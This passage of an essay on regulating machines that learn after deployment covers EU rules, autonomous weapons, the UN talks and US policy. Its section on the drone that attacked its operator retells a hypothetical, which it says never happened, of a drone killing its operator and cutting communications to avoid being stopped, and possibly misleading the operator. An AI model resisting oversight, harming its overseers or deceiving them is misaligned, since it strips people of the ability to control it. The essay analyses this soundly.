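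July's *Digital Omnibus* changed the law again by removing machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls this a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards can't replace legal protections.

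The objection has some force, but the gap is smaller than it sounds, because the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products won't apply before August 2028 either, and the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning start in January 2027. A more lasting concern is that, under the amendment, AI intended only for purposes such as "performance optimisation" doesn't fulfil a safety function. A controller designed only to raise output would therefore probably fall outside the AI-specific rules, even though optimising output can endanger workers. The general ban on learning hazardous settings would still apply to it, so that ban matters more than the controller's category.

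### Weapons that change after testing

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and any machinery specially designed for military or police use. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces therefore work under different rules, which contain much less about learning.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Not all such weapons use AI. One that learned in use might come to recognise new camouflage, ignore decoys or navigate despite jamming. Learning could help a weapon more than it helps a factory, because an enemy deliberately looks for mistakes that a fixed system will repeat, as researchers did with KataGo.

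However, the enemy can also feed a learning weapon misleading data, and reliable feedback is scarce. Suppose a weapon destroys 100 vehicles, 20 of which were carrying civilians, and nobody can inspect the wrecks. If its records count all 100 as military vehicles, retraining will make it more confident about the same mistakes. As in the ECMO loop, acting on the prediction destroys the evidence against it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls it a "model feedback loop" when a model's training data depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions. In combat, the most likely side effect is that the weapon attacks people or objects it has wrongly learned to treat as targets.

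The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It bases this on existing law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A commander can't meet these requirements without a good idea of what the weapon will do.

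Learning after activation makes legal review much harder, because lawyers can't review behaviour that a weapon hasn't learned yet. The ICRC has long treated such learning as a particular concern. Its position doesn't rule out all learning, since a drone that learned only to save its battery might stay predictable. A weapon that no longer learns could also be unpredictable if nobody had tested it in the conditions where it was used. China made a similar point in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, where it considered banning weapons that could learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. But a weapon would also have to be impossible to stop once started and meet several other conditions, so few real weapons would qualify.

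The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before deployment. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, and if a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work.

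A weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules during a mission could hardly meet that last requirement, because nobody would have time to test the new rules. The directive therefore points towards gated updates, although it doesn't explicitly prohibit learning in use. Its limits are weaker than a statute's. The word "appropriate" leaves much to the department's judgement, and a senior official can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

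### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to finish one by the end of the year.

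They agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The experts had already agreed on some elements of an instrument before the conference.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision in Geneva even when support is wide. The month before, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The countries most able to build learning weapons have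 the least to gain from giving them up. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, including those that learn after activation.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing and operations in the US Air Force, told a conference in London the best-known story about a military machine with a narrow goal. The events in it never happened. In the story, a drone scores points for destroying enemy missile sites, but a human operator can forbid an attack. The drone loses points each time the operator refuses, so it kills the operator. When its trainers teach it not to do that, it destroys the communications tower that the operator uses to give orders.

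News outlets reported this as the result of a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, although he thought the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

The story still usefully illustrates an incomplete proxy. The trainers prohibited one bad action but left the incentive for it in place, so the drone found another way to avoid being stopped. If they had given points only for sites the operator had approved, the drone would have gained nothing by killing the operator or cutting off contact. It would, however, have had a reason to mislead the operator into approving more sites.

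Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, the drone would need to be more capable than its narrow task suggests, because it would have to work out that destroying the tower would stop the orders. A program that could only recognise missile sites and steer towards them might still mistake a school for one, which is a more realistic danger for a simple learning weapon.

### What each choice costs

The fields differ mainly in what the machine may change before somebody has to check it.

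| Field | What it may learn without a new check | What requires a check first | Main cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, under the FDA | Very little that affects its medical output | Each new version, under a plan approved in advance | Slower updates, and people to gather reliable test data |
| Manufacturing, under EU rules from January 2027 | Better ways to work inside fixed limits | The limits themselves, and any self-evolving safety component | Lost efficiency, and proof that everything inside the limits is safe |
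| Combat, under US policy | Nothing that could weaken safety features, on a strict reading | Changes made after initial operational testing | Slower adaptation to an enemy |

Letting a machine learn freely within fixed limits works when its dangers come mostly from where it can go and how hard it can push, because engineers can measure both. It doesn't work for the sepsis software, which could stop giving a useful warning without breaking any such limits, since giving fewer warnings looks harmless. Medicine needs checks on what the software has learned, based on data that the software's own success hasn't distorted.

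The case for free learning is strongest in combat, where waiting for approval could get soldiers killed, but a check doesn't have to take months. Cursor tests and releases a new version of its coding agent about every five hours. An air force could collect data from many drones, retrain them at a base and test the new version before the next mission. Testing a weapon properly would take longer than testing a coding assistant, but an air force that updated its drones every few days would still adapt much faster than one that replaced them every few years. It would give up only the ability to change targeting rules during a mission, when nobody can check what the weapon has learned.

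There is also disagreement about who should be liable when a machine's learning causes harm. In a column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter. He argues that once developers have built safeguards that can survive later learning, the organisations that use continually learning models should be strictly liable for any harm the models cause. This would give hospitals and factories a strong reason to be careful about what their machines learn from. An article in Social Europe argues instead that, in workplaces, responsibility should stay with the people who design the technology.

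Matthan's rule makes sense for a law firm that chooses to train a model on its own documents. It makes much less sense for the sepsis software if the company that sold it also designed the yearly retraining. The hospital would have used the product as intended, treated its patients well and kept accurate records. Only the company could have foreseen that retraining on those records would make the next version stop giving warnings.
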